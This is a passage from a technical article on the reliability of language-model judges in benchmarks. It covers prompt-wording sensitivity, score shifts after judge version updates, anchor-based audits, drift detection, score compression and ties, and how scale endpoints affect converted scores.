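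Five runs of an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average fell well below that, to 0.24 according to the paper's text or 0.40 according to its breakdown by task and judge. Some judges stayed consistent. The open model gpt-oss-120B reached 0.85 when checking answers against a reference, and Kimi-K2.5 reached 0.90 when checking them against supporting evidence. The figure for identical prompts comes from only 100 samples per judge, and part of the drop is probably due to wordings that name different criteria.

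For the ranking test, one judge scored four models on 100 samples per task using each of the five prompts. Subasic and colleagues repeated this on three sets of samples and averaged the results.

| What the judge scored | Average Kendall's tau between rankings | Changes of leader |
|---|---|---|
| General quality, everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 1 of 4 |
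| General quality, dialogue with personas | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.64 | 2 of 4 |
| Correctness of answers, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 3 of 4 |

On SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to last. Four models make six pairs, so a tau of 0.18 means that, assuming no ties, the rankings from two prompts differed on the order of two or three pairs on average.

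Agreement on individual verdicts was a poor guide to the stability of the ranking. The MT-Bench prompts had an average kappa of 0.28, yet on everyday dialogue all five ranked the models in the same order. The correctness prompts had a higher kappa, 0.47, but produced the least stable ranking, possibly because the four models answered the SQuAD questions about equally well, so small changes were enough to reorder them. The experiment didn't measure how often the order changes when the prompt stays the same, so random variation may explain some of the reversals.

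### Why averages can be steadier than verdicts

Rankings were much more stable in a study of judges for research-level mathematics. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B score proposed solutions under three prompts, averaging 64 calls per solution for each prompt. The rankings from their own prompt, which used a 1–10 scale, and from a prompt with a 0–7 scale had Spearman correlations of 0.961 and 0.954 for the two judges. The third prompt, which asked only whether the solution was correct, gave correlations of 0.912 to 0.950 with the other two.

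These prompts differed in rubric and scale as well as wording, which makes the agreement more impressive. But the study ranked solutions, not models, and half of the solutions to each problem were wrong. A mix of right and wrong solutions is easier to rank consistently than several models of similar strength. The rankings also weren't especially accurate, since the solution that gpt-oss-120B scored highest was correct only 67% of the time.

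Averages can remain stable because changes in individual verdicts cancel out. Suppose a new wording reverses 45 of the judge's verdicts (9%) in 500 comparisons between a model and a baseline. If wins turn into losses about as often as losses turn into wins, the typical net change is √45, or about seven wins, which moves the win rate by 1.3 points. If all 45 change in the same direction, the win rate moves by nine points. Even then, the ranking stays the same if every model loses nine points, which might happen if the new wording makes the judge stricter with all of them.

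Changes cancel out less when there are fewer comparisons, so with 50, the same 9% would typically move the win rate by about four points. Even with 500 comparisons, two models one point apart could easily swap places.

Scoring more items doesn't remove the error if the wording favours one model's style. For example, an instruction that mentions "level of detail" may raise the scores of a model that writes long answers and leave the others unchanged. Repeated calls don't remove this error either, because it is systematic. The 64 calls per prompt in the mathematics study therefore left any difference between prompts in place.

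### Using one wording, several wordings or a range

The simplest choice is one fixed prompt. If the benchmark's builder publishes it word for word, others can repeat the test, and new models face the same instruction as old ones. The results still depend on the wording, though, and the builder is unlikely to find one correct wording. On three datasets with human ratings, Subasic and colleagues found that the best variant's correlation with those ratings exceeded the original prompt's by at most 0.02, and no variant was best on all three. The builder should also choose the wording before seeing any results, since someone who tries five prompts could otherwise publish the one that puts a favoured model first.

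Averaging scores over several wordings of the prompt makes the result depend less on any one of them. In the same study, scores averaged over five prompts correlated with human ratings at 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the original prompt. Keeping only the items for which at least three of the five prompts produced the same score raised the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.63. But on tasks with a rating scale, 41% of items had no such majority, and a ranking that drops them leaves out many of the hardest cases. When Subasic and colleagues used the average for those items instead, the result was better than plain averaging on only one of the three datasets.

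Using five prompts takes five times as many calls as using one. To reduce this, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the original prompt's score would match the majority, so that only the other items need more prompts. They estimate that this takes about two calls per item. However, the classifier recognises 69% of the items where the score matches, and their calculation applies that figure to all items. On rating tasks, where the original prompt matched the majority in only 44% of cases, the published error rates imply about three calls per item.

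Some of the benefit may come from judging each item five times, since the study didn't test five calls with the same prompt. In theory, different prompts should do better if they are equally valid. Let the score's standard deviation be w between prompts and r between repeated runs of the same prompt. The average of n calls spread evenly over k prompts then has a variance of w²/k + r²/n. With w = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 0.46 for five calls with one prompt and 0.29 for one call with each of five prompts.

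A benchmark can also use several wordings without extra calls to the judge. Its builder can randomly assign one wording to each question and use it to judge every model's response to that question. The final average then reflects all the wordings, although each individual score still depends on one.

Reporting a range of ranks requires the same calls as reporting an average, but also shows how much the wording matters. On SQuAD v2, a report would list GPT-4o as first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus as first to fourth, so readers could see that the test does not establish which is better. With an average, each model would get a single place and readers would not see this overlap. The range covers only the wordings tried, and adding more can only widen it, so reports should include the number of prompts and their full text.

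## Replacing the judge with a new version

Replacing the judge with a new version can change scores much more than rewording its prompt. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had several versions of commercial models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, on a scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 3 or 4 to 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released seven months later, gave a 3 or 4 to 10% of the same papers under the same prompt. On 60 randomly chosen papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from a 1 or 2 to a 3 or 4.

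Random variation can't explain falls this large. When Guo ran each of these four judges again on a set of 24 papers, one to five papers switched between the accept and reject sides. Telling the judges that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions didn't bring their acceptance rates together. On the same 24 papers, Opus 4.6 then placed 92% on the accept side and Opus 5.5 placed 12%, so a pass mark that suits one version can fail with the next.

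### How an update can look like a change in the models

A prompt such as "rate the answer from 1 to 10" doesn't define how good an answer must be to earn a 7. That depends on the judge's training, so it can change when a new version is trained. Suppose Model X averages 7.4 on a benchmark in March. In June the provider replaces the judge with a version that scores everything 0.5 lower. In July an equally good Model Y averages 6.9 and ranks below X. If a team uses the same judge to score its own product every week, the update looks like a sudden fall in the product's quality.

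The team may not know that the judge has been updated. Sunkavalli notes that some model names are aliases, which a provider can redirect to a newer version. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, scores shifted by up to 133 points out of 1,000 between versions.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) use the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for cases where replacing the judge changes the result, although the responses are fixed, and the judge's accuracy alone doesn't reveal why. They compared four successive MiniMax judges on three sets of pairwise comparisons with human labels. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Similar accuracy doesn't make the releases interchangeable, because two judges that are each right on 80% of pairs can disagree on as many as 40%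 if they make their mistakes on different pairs.

### Moved origin, changed order and lost resolution

A more useful description separates the ways in which two versions can differ. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write a judge's score for a response x as

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists how well the response does on each criterion, such as accuracy and clarity. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and w·z(x) is the weighted total. The offset b raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and g converts the result into a score on the scale. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g.

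In the example below, the old version gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4. The last three columns show what happens when one part of the formula changes.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Old score | Moved origin (b) | Changed order (w) | Lost resolution (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 7 |
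| D | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 7 |

When only b changes, every response's score moves by the same amount, in this case down one point. The order stays the same, but with a pass mark of 6, only A now passes, whereas A, B and D passed before. Adding one point to the new scores restores the old ones. This is recalibration, and it also works if the shift varies along the scale, as long as each old score corresponds to one new score.

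A change in w is harder to correct for. The new version in the table gives accuracy a weight of 0.3 and clarity 0.7, so A falls from first place to last, although the average of the four scores rises only from 6.55 to 6.78. No conversion table can reproduce the new scores from the old ones, because B and D both scored 6.6 under the old version but score 6.3 and 7.8 under the new one. Either the new version has to rescore every response, or the benchmark has to keep the old judge.

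If g becomes too flat, different totals receive the same mark. In the last column, g squeezes the four totals so close to 7 that they all round to 7. Recalibration could change each 7 to a 6.5, but it couldn't separate the responses again. Zhang and Yang recommend withholding a judge in this state.

The formula uses the same z for both versions, which assumes that they find the same strengths and weaknesses in every response and differ only in how they score them. Guo's results contradict this. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from two Opus versions' reviews of 79 papers and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate what remained. In two runs, it placed 35% and 38% of the Opus 4.6 reviews on the accept side, but only 1% of the Opus 5.5 reviews. Tone accounted for only part of this gap, since 24 points remained after Guo had the reviews rewritten in neutral language. The three classes therefore describe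 how scores behave after an update but don't identify the cause.

### Three updates tested on 348 research proposals

Zhang and Yang tested updates to three open-weight judges, whose weights anyone can download and keep unchanged. The judges scored 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, at a temperature of 0.6. Of these, 48 served as a fixed set of anchors for comparing versions: 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 not selected for quality. The researchers registered the prompts and analysis for each stage before collecting its verdicts, and logged 17 later amendments. The project took 14,882 calls, including follow-up tests on code and on commercial judges.

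The table gives shifts measured in standard deviations of the scores. All its figures except the shift on anchors come from other proposals, 220 for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

| Update | Shift, anchors | Shift, other proposals | Kendall's tau between versions | Top 30% replaced | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5→3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
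| Gemma 3→4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1→3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Newer judges are not always stricter. The newer version of Qwen was more lenient than the older one, and Gemma's shift on the 220 proposals was too small to distinguish from zero.

Gemma's average shift was small, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as a sign that the new version ranks proposals differently. The reversal isn't conclusive by itself and is weaker evidence than the low tau, because a judge that simply used more of the scale would also score weak proposals lower and strong ones higher.

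A change in the ranking can also be an improvement. Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with the human reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

Mistral-Small 3.2 is the clearest failure, giving 93% of the 300 proposals the same score. This accounts for the 86% of pairs that tied, since 0.93² is about 0.86. Its top 30% therefore depends largely on how the software breaks ties. Two unrelated selections of 30% would differ in 70% of their members on average, not much more than the 59% in the table.

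The judge failed to turn its assessment of the proposals into a number, but it could still tell them apart in other ways. It wrote a specific explanation for each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked only for a list of defects, it listed an average of 8.75 defects for flawed anchors and 8.0 for sound ones.

The spread of the scores also depended on the prompt. On the 48 anchors, the standard deviation was 0.31 under the original wording and 0.53 under a paraphrase, compared with 0.94 for Mistral-Small 3.1. The paraphrase reduced the share of anchors with the most common score from 90% to 65%. Changing the temperature made almost no difference.

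The failure didn't extend to code. On 48 short Python programs, half of them with a planted bug, the new Mistral separated correct from faulty code almost as well as the old one, and it gave its most common score to only 31% of them. Its average score rose from 5.04 to 6.83, so a pass mark set for the old version would still have been wrong. Qwen, which had become more lenient on proposals, showed no detectable shift on code. A builder therefore can't use a version's results in one field to predict its behavior in another.

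Zhang and Yang also considered whether the scores differed because the newer versions knew more about the proposals' subjects. If so, giving both versions the same facts should have brought their scores closer together. With Qwen, the gap shrank from 0.32 standard deviations to 0.24 with relevant facts and to 0.15 with facts that revealed nothing about the proposal, so the change seems to have come from the extra text itself rather than the information in it. The test doesn't rule out every difference in knowledge, because the facts covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found.

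### How much of the reordering is random variation

Zhang and Yang say Qwen's update mainly shifted the origin of its scoring scale, but 37% of the proposals in its top group changed. Some of that turnover would have occurred without an update, because the judges had scored each proposal only once and repeated scores differ. To measure how much, Zhang and Yang had every version score the proposals a second time.

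| Update | Top 30% replaced by the update | Replaced on re-running the old / new version | Tau between versions | Tau on re-running the old / new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5→3.6 | 37% | 24% / 29% | 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 3→4 | 39% | 24% / 11% | 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1→3.2 | 59% | 38% / 3% | 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.76 |

If the two Qwen versions differed only by random variation, the update should have replaced roughly 24% to 29% of the top group. It replaced 37%, so random variation between runs doesn't explain about 10 percentage points of the change. The new Mistral's figure is 3% because a fixed tie-breaking rule selects nearly the same proposals each time, so it isn't evidence of stability.

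Zhang and Yang report that turnover after the updates exceeded the average re-run turnover by 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The Qwen figure is close to what the table implies, but subtraction gives about 21 for Gemma and 39 for Mistral, so the published figures for those two must come from a different calculation. All of these figures show that the updates reordered proposals by more than chance.

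The label "moved origin" is therefore only partly right for Qwen. It fits the average score, because a conversion based on 40 or more randomly chosen proposals typically removed at least three quarters of the shift. But tau is lower between the versions than between repeated runs of either one, which counts as a changed order under Zhang and Yang's rule. The margin is narrow, though the anchors show the same pattern, with 0.65 between versions and 0.78 and 0.72 on re-running. Someone who needs only an average could recalibrate Qwen's scores, but someone who needs the order should rescore everything, preferably with several calls per response.

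Guo found a similar mixture in commercial judges. Opus 4.6 and 5.5 also estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version on another set. The update preserved most of the ranking but made the pass mark useless. When each version accepted the top 30% by its own estimates, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, while two random selections of that size would agree on about 32. With their original marks, the versions agreed on only 32 papers, because Opus 4.6 accepted far more of them than Opus 5.5.

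### A test of about 200 calls before switching

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors before using it. The anchors must come from the benchmark's own field and include responses known to be good and bad. About 200 calls are enough to score them repeatedly and work through three questions in order:

1. Does the new version give more than half the anchors the same score, or separate good from bad ones by less than 0.30 standard deviations? If so, don't use it.
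2. Is tau between the versions lower than tau for either version against itself? If so, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions fall on different sides of the pass mark for more than 10% of anchors? If so, recalibrate.

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds by convention and formalised them after they had data from the three updates, so the rule's success on those updates is weak evidence. They then applied the resolution and pass-mark thresholds, unchanged, to two pairs of commercial models. The rule's recommendation was to recalibrate in both cases. Judging became stricter from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and more lenient from DeepSeek's V4 Flash to V4 Pro.

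The question about order is less convincing. For every pair of versions on which Zhang and Yang measured all three values, tau between versions was lower than both re-run values. For the OpenAI pair, it was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92. Taken literally, the rule would have required rescoring in every case and never allowed recalibration. To be usable, it would have to specify how large a drop matters.

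The shift measured on anchors can also be larger or smaller than the shift on other proposals. For Gemma, it was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 on the other proposals. For the OpenAI pair, it was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on 220 proposals. The two OpenAI versions disagreed on whether the score reached the pass mark for 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the proposals. In an analysis that Zhang and Yang added afterwards, recalibrating on the anchors reduced that 33% to 19%.

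Anchors need to cover the range of scores that the judge will give in use, or the conversion can be badly wrong. Gemma 3 scored its anchors only between 6 and 8, and the line fitted to 24 of them was roughly "new score = 2.5 × old score − 11.7", which would turn an old score of 4 into −1.7.

The number of anchors needed depends on the size of the shift to be detected. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 were enough for judges that still discriminated well. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays would usually have revealed four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

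### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

An audit before switching helps only if the user knows about the switch. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) deals with a product that is scored continuously, where scores could fall because the product got worse or because the judge changed without notice. The method adds anchor responses, whose human scores are fixed, to the stream of new responses. A change in the product can't affect these anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on them changes, the judge must have changed.

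The gap also varies by chance, so checking it repeatedly leads to false alarms. After every anchor, Li ran a common test that allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. It raised an alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

Li instead uses a betting scheme. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, at each anchor, that the gap has moved from its original average. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks. Five criteria with two directions each make ten such bets, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

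If the judge has changed, the money grows. Li rescales the gap to run from 0 to 1, which halves any change in it. If the judge begins scoring every anchor 0.16 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap falls by 0.08, and a bet of one unit per unit of gap multiplies the money by 1.08 at each anchor. The money passes 100 after 60 anchors, or 300 responses if the judge scores one anchor for every five responses.

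A separate monitor watches the product's scores for a decline. If only that monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the product. If an alarm on the anchors comes first, or within a set waiting period after the product alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. It does the same when both the product and the judge have changed, because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable.

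Li tested the method on assistant responses and on summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. The judge or the product changed after item 300. The judge change was a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, a stricter prompt for the same model, or an artificial 0.25 reduction in scores with added noise. To simulate a worse product, Li selected responses that the main judge scored low but a cheaper judge scored high.

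With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five items, the method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 streams of assistant responses and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy case because the new judge was more lenient and the product monitor checks only for declines. The switch was a deliberate change from one model to another, although Li calls it a silent version update.

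The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the product's scores as well. It lowered helpfulness scores for assistant responses by 0.15 and overall scores for summaries by 0.23. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of assistant responses and all 120 streams of summaries. Half of these streams also contained a worse product. With a waiting period of 50 items, the method was correct in 91 streams of assistant responses and 115 streams of summaries.

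With too few anchors, the method can give the wrong answer. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 items, it attributed the artificial judge change to the product in 48 of 60 streams of assistant responses and 58 of 60 streams of summaries. The judge's lower scores set off the product monitor long before the anchors could reveal that the judge had changed. Scoring the product more often therefore requires scoring the anchors more often too.

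The method is better at recognising a changed judge than a worse product. When only the product had declined, it identified the decline in 41 of 60 streams of assistant responses and 56 of 60 streams of summaries, and missed most of the rest. It also assumes that the human scores remain a valid standard. Because it pools anchors from all topics, it may overlook a judge that changes on only one. If a benchmark has a stored set of responses, its maintainers can check the judge directly by having the current version rescore the responses of a few models already in the ranking whenever a new model joins.

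## Checking how much of the scale the judge uses

A bar chart of the scores would have shown that Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the research proposals the same score. Most score compression is less obvious. A judge may use a dozen different scores but still give most responses one of three, and the average score won't reveal this. Checking for compression requires only the scores already collected.

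### Counting marks, ties and effective levels

The first step is to plot how often the judge gave each mark and count the distinct marks. The count alone is a weak measure, because a mark the judge gave once counts as much as one it gave a thousand times. The count also grows with the number of responses scored. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 distinct marks when DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 15,406 responses from 0 to 100, but only about 28 in random samples a third that size.

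The tie probability, which is the chance that two randomly chosen responses receive the same mark, is more informative. It equals the sum of the squared shares of responses at each mark. If a judge gives 50% of responses an 8, 25% a 7 and 25% a 9, the tie probability is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, or 37.5%, whether the scale runs from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100.

Gondara and colleagues convert the tie probability into an effective number of levels, which is the number of marks that would give the same result if the judge used them all equally often. With k equally used marks, the tie probability is 1/k, so 37.5% corresponds to 1/0.375, or about 2.7 levels. They also use a version based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread. In the example, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 1.04, and its exponential is about 2.8. The entropy version gives more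 weight to rarely used marks and is never smaller than the first, so readers need to know which version a published figure uses. Neither version changed by more than 0.3% in the smaller samples.

In small samples, the sum of squared shares overstates the tie probability because it includes the chance of drawing the same response twice. With a few dozen responses, counting the tied pairs directly is better.

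For a ranking, the ties that matter most are between different models' responses to the same prompt, and these can be more common than the overall tie rate. For DeepSeek's 0–100 scores, the tie probability across all responses was 14%, but in 45% of prompts at least two responses shared the highest score. Each prompt has four responses, which make six pairs that could tie, and responses to the same prompt are probably also more alike than responses to different prompts.

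### Crowded tops, crowded middles and round numbers

The chart also shows where the scores cluster. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score its own answers to 2,284 benchmark questions from 0 to 5. It gave 78.9% of them a 5. The probability that two random answers both got a 5 is 0.789², or 62%, so the judge used the equivalent of at most 1.6 equally used levels. Some of this clustering is justified, because the questions include mathematics problems that the model usually solves. But even on Arena-Hard's open-ended prompts, the average score was 97.4% of the maximum, which left a better model almost no room to score higher. Crowding at the top hides differences between strong models, which are often the ones readers of a ranking care about.

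A judge that crowds its scores in the middle avoids both ends of the scale, so poor responses score too high and excellent ones too low. This pulls the models' averages together, and the same amount of random variation can then more easily change their order. Gemma 3 came close to crowding in the middle when it scored every anchor between 6 and 8, although a quarter of them were proposals chosen for their flaws.

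Judges also tend to give round numbers. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five made up 99.6% of DeepSeek's scores, 95.9% of Qwen3.5 9B's and 74.7% of Nemotron 3 Nano's. Four scores, 85, 75, 45 and 65, made up 70% of DeepSeek's total. Rounding to the nearest five would do little harm if the judge used all 21 multiples evenly. Nemotron gave the fewest round numbers, but its scores also agreed least with the dataset's reference scores, so avoiding round numbers doesn't in itself make a judge better. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) had already reported skewed ratings.

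Sometimes a judge's scores fall into two groups with nothing between them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that three human examiners and 26 language models gave to 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. The scale ran from 0 to 10 in half points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nine answers a 3.5 and the other six a 7.5, so 51 of the 105 possible pairs of answers tied. In the published scores, each human examiner had between 9 and 24 tied pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 16.

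Haiku's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe the failure as a collapse of the scale, not of the reasoning. Across all 150 answers in the study, Haiku added only a few scores of 1.5 and 5.5. Fifteen answers are a small sample, but the human scores are a useful comparison. One experienced examiner used only five different marks, so a judge that leaves most of a scale unused isn't necessarily worse than a person.

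Compression can also make a judge look more consistent, just as rewording seemed to matter less after Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five coherence scores into two. A high repeat rate is therefore weak evidence of consistency without the tie probability.

### What a longer scale adds

Gondara and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tested how much the scoring format affects ties. DeepSeek, Qwen and Nemotron judged the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in five formats. Three were pointwise: accept or reject, a score from 1 to 5, and a score from 0 to 100. The other two compared responses, either with one fixed response per prompt or between every pair of responses to the prompt. In every format, the judges considered the same four qualities, gave no written reasoning, and always output the most probable token.

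The table gives the range across the three judges. The last column shows how often the response with the highest score was also one of the best according to the GPT-4 scores supplied with the dataset. A random choice would be one of the best 36% of the time.

| Format | Effective levels (from tie probability) | Prompts with a tie for the highest score | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
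| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Comparison with one fixed response | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Comparison of every pair | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The 0–100 scale has about 20 times as many marks as the 1–5 scale but only two to three times as many effective levels. The entropy version gives 9.1 to 12.4 levels for 0–100, so Gondara and colleagues put the scale's overall value at 7 to 12 levels. When the judge can only accept or reject, a program that selects the best response to each prompt has to choose at random between tied responses more than 75% of the time.

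The format explained 97% of the variation in tie probability across the 15 combinations of judge and format, while the judge explained only 0.4%. This is partly because a two-mark scale can't produce a tie probability below 50%. But the judges were also similar in how much of each scale they used. They used 66% to 100% of the levels on the two short scales and only 7% to 10% on the 0–100 scale.

Fewer ties don't guarantee better judgments. Comparing every pair produced the most levels and the fewest ties, but its top choices matched GPT-4's less often than those from the 0–100 scale. Each pair appeared in only one order, so position bias caused at least part of this lower agreement and some of the extra levels. On prompts with four responses, DeepSeek chose the last one listed 44.6% of the time and Nemotron chose the first one 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position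 had no effect.

The reference also limits these results, since GPT-4's scores aren't human ratings. Still, the tie figures don't depend on it.

### How tau-b hides ties

Kendall's tau has two main versions, which treat ties differently. Tau-a, the version defined earlier, divides by the total number of pairs, n. Tau-b has the same numerator but divides by √((n−t₁)(n−t₂)), where t₁ is the number of pairs tied by the judge and t₂ the number tied in the reference. This denominator is smaller than n when there are ties.

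Gondara and colleagues give the example of three responses whose reference order is a, b, c. A judge accepts a and b and rejects c. It orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3, or 0.67, and tau-b is 2/√(2×3), or 0.82. But someone who wants the best response must choose between a and b at random and will pick b half the time. Breaking the tie at random gives either the correct order, with a tau of 1, or the order b, a, c, with a tau of 1/3. The average is 2/3, the same as tau-a.

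The two versions ranked DeepSeek's pointwise formats in opposite orders:

| Format | Tau-a | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.222 | 0.548 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.344 | 0.527 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.384 | 0.515 |

The coarsest scale looks best by tau-b but worst by tau-a, and the tau-a result agrees with how often each format's top choice matched GPT-4's. A similar effect may have helped raise the tau of Liu and colleagues' whole-number scores above that of the expected scores. A study that reports "Kendall's tau" for a judge with many ties should therefore name the version, and anyone using the scores to select responses should look at tau-a.

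### Whether the ties affected trained models

Gondara and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect a model trained on the selected responses. They used DeepSeek's scores in each format to select 10%, 25% or 50% of the prompts, with the best response to each, and trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on each selection. They trained 66 models in total, including those for the comparison conditions. The models answered 300 new prompts, and four other judges compared the answers with reference answers.

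Selecting by score was better than selecting at random in many of the tests. With half of the prompts, selecting on the 1–5 scale raised the win rate by 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. But no format beat another according to more than one of the four judges, even though the formats chose very different data. At the 10% level, two formats' selections overlapped by only 2% on average.

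The formats may still differ in quality. Accept or reject did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 combinations of judge and selection size, and worse than the 0–100 scale in 11. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about three to five points, so it could have missed a smaller disadvantage, such as the two-point gap that can decide a place in a ranking. It also tested only one dataset and one trained model.

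### Where the range begins and ends

Researchers often convert scores from different scales to a 0–100 range with the formula (score − minimum)/(maximum − minimum) × 100. This assumes a judge adjusts its scores to the scale. Kim and colleagues tested the assumption by having GPT-5-mini judge the same answers on thirteen scales, including 0–1, 0–5, 0–1000, −5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48. The prompts were otherwise the same.

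On Arena-Hard, the average converted score was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale, 93.3 on both 0–10 and 0–100, and 88.3 on the scale from 0.3 to 0.7. Across the six main benchmarks, 14.2% of the converted scores differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Some of these differences may be random, because the comparison doesn't subtract the variation that occurs when the judge uses the same scale twice. Tasks that call for an overall judgment of quality, such as writing, were more affected than tasks with a checkable answer.

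Kim and colleagues varied the range's width and endpoints separately to find out which mattered. The last column below shows how often the converted score differed by more than 10 points from the score on a 0–100 scale, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Range | Most common score | Share of answers | Same score converted to 0–100 | Differs by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 to 15.74 | 15.74 | 42.0% | 100 | 9.6% |
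| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 100 | 15.9% |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |

In the last row, the problem was that the judge often gave a good answer 7.0 even though the maximum was 7.2. A 7.0 converts to 100 on a scale from 6 to 7, but to only 80 on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. Both scales are one point wide, so width can't explain the difference. The converted score depended mostly on whether the judge's preferred marks lay at the top of the range or some way below it.

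The width of the range had a smaller effect. When Kim and colleagues kept the minimum at 0.74 and raised the maximum from 1.48 to 15.74, the share of large differences fell from 16.0% to 9.6%. Decimals in the range weren't a problem in themselves. On the range from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often gave a 2.0, which still converted to about 95 because it was so close to the maximum.

Some judges' scores changed much less than others' when the scale changed. Kim and colleagues compared scores on the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales for answers to science and mathematics questions. The two scores differed by more than 10 points on 5.3% of the answers for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

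Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or perfect answer reduced the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 range that differed greatly from the 0–5 scores. For a set of mathematics problems, the share fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, where "perfect" is harder to define, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The instruction's drawback is that it encourages the judge to use the top mark, which 95.4% of the mathematics answers then received.

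These shifts didn't change the ranking of models. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score eight models on six scales, and the order was the same on every scale for both Arena-Hard and the mathematics problems. Two of the scales lowered the average Arena-Hard score by more than nine points, but they affected all eight models. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5-mini, and most were several points apart, so models with closer scores might have changed places.

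Comparing models scored on different scales can still reverse their order. GPT-5-mini ranked first on every scale, but it scored 96.4 on the 0–5 scale and 89.2 on the 0.74–1.48 scale. The second-placed model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 91.1 on the 0–5 scale, so comparing that score with GPT-5-mini's 89.2 would wrongly put gpt-oss-120B first. A benchmark should therefore use one ordinary scale, such as 0–10 or 0–100, for every model and publish its endpoints.

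### Calculating an expected score

The expected score can separate responses that receive the same mark. Suppose a judge scores responses X and Y from 1 to 9, and its next token has these probabilities:

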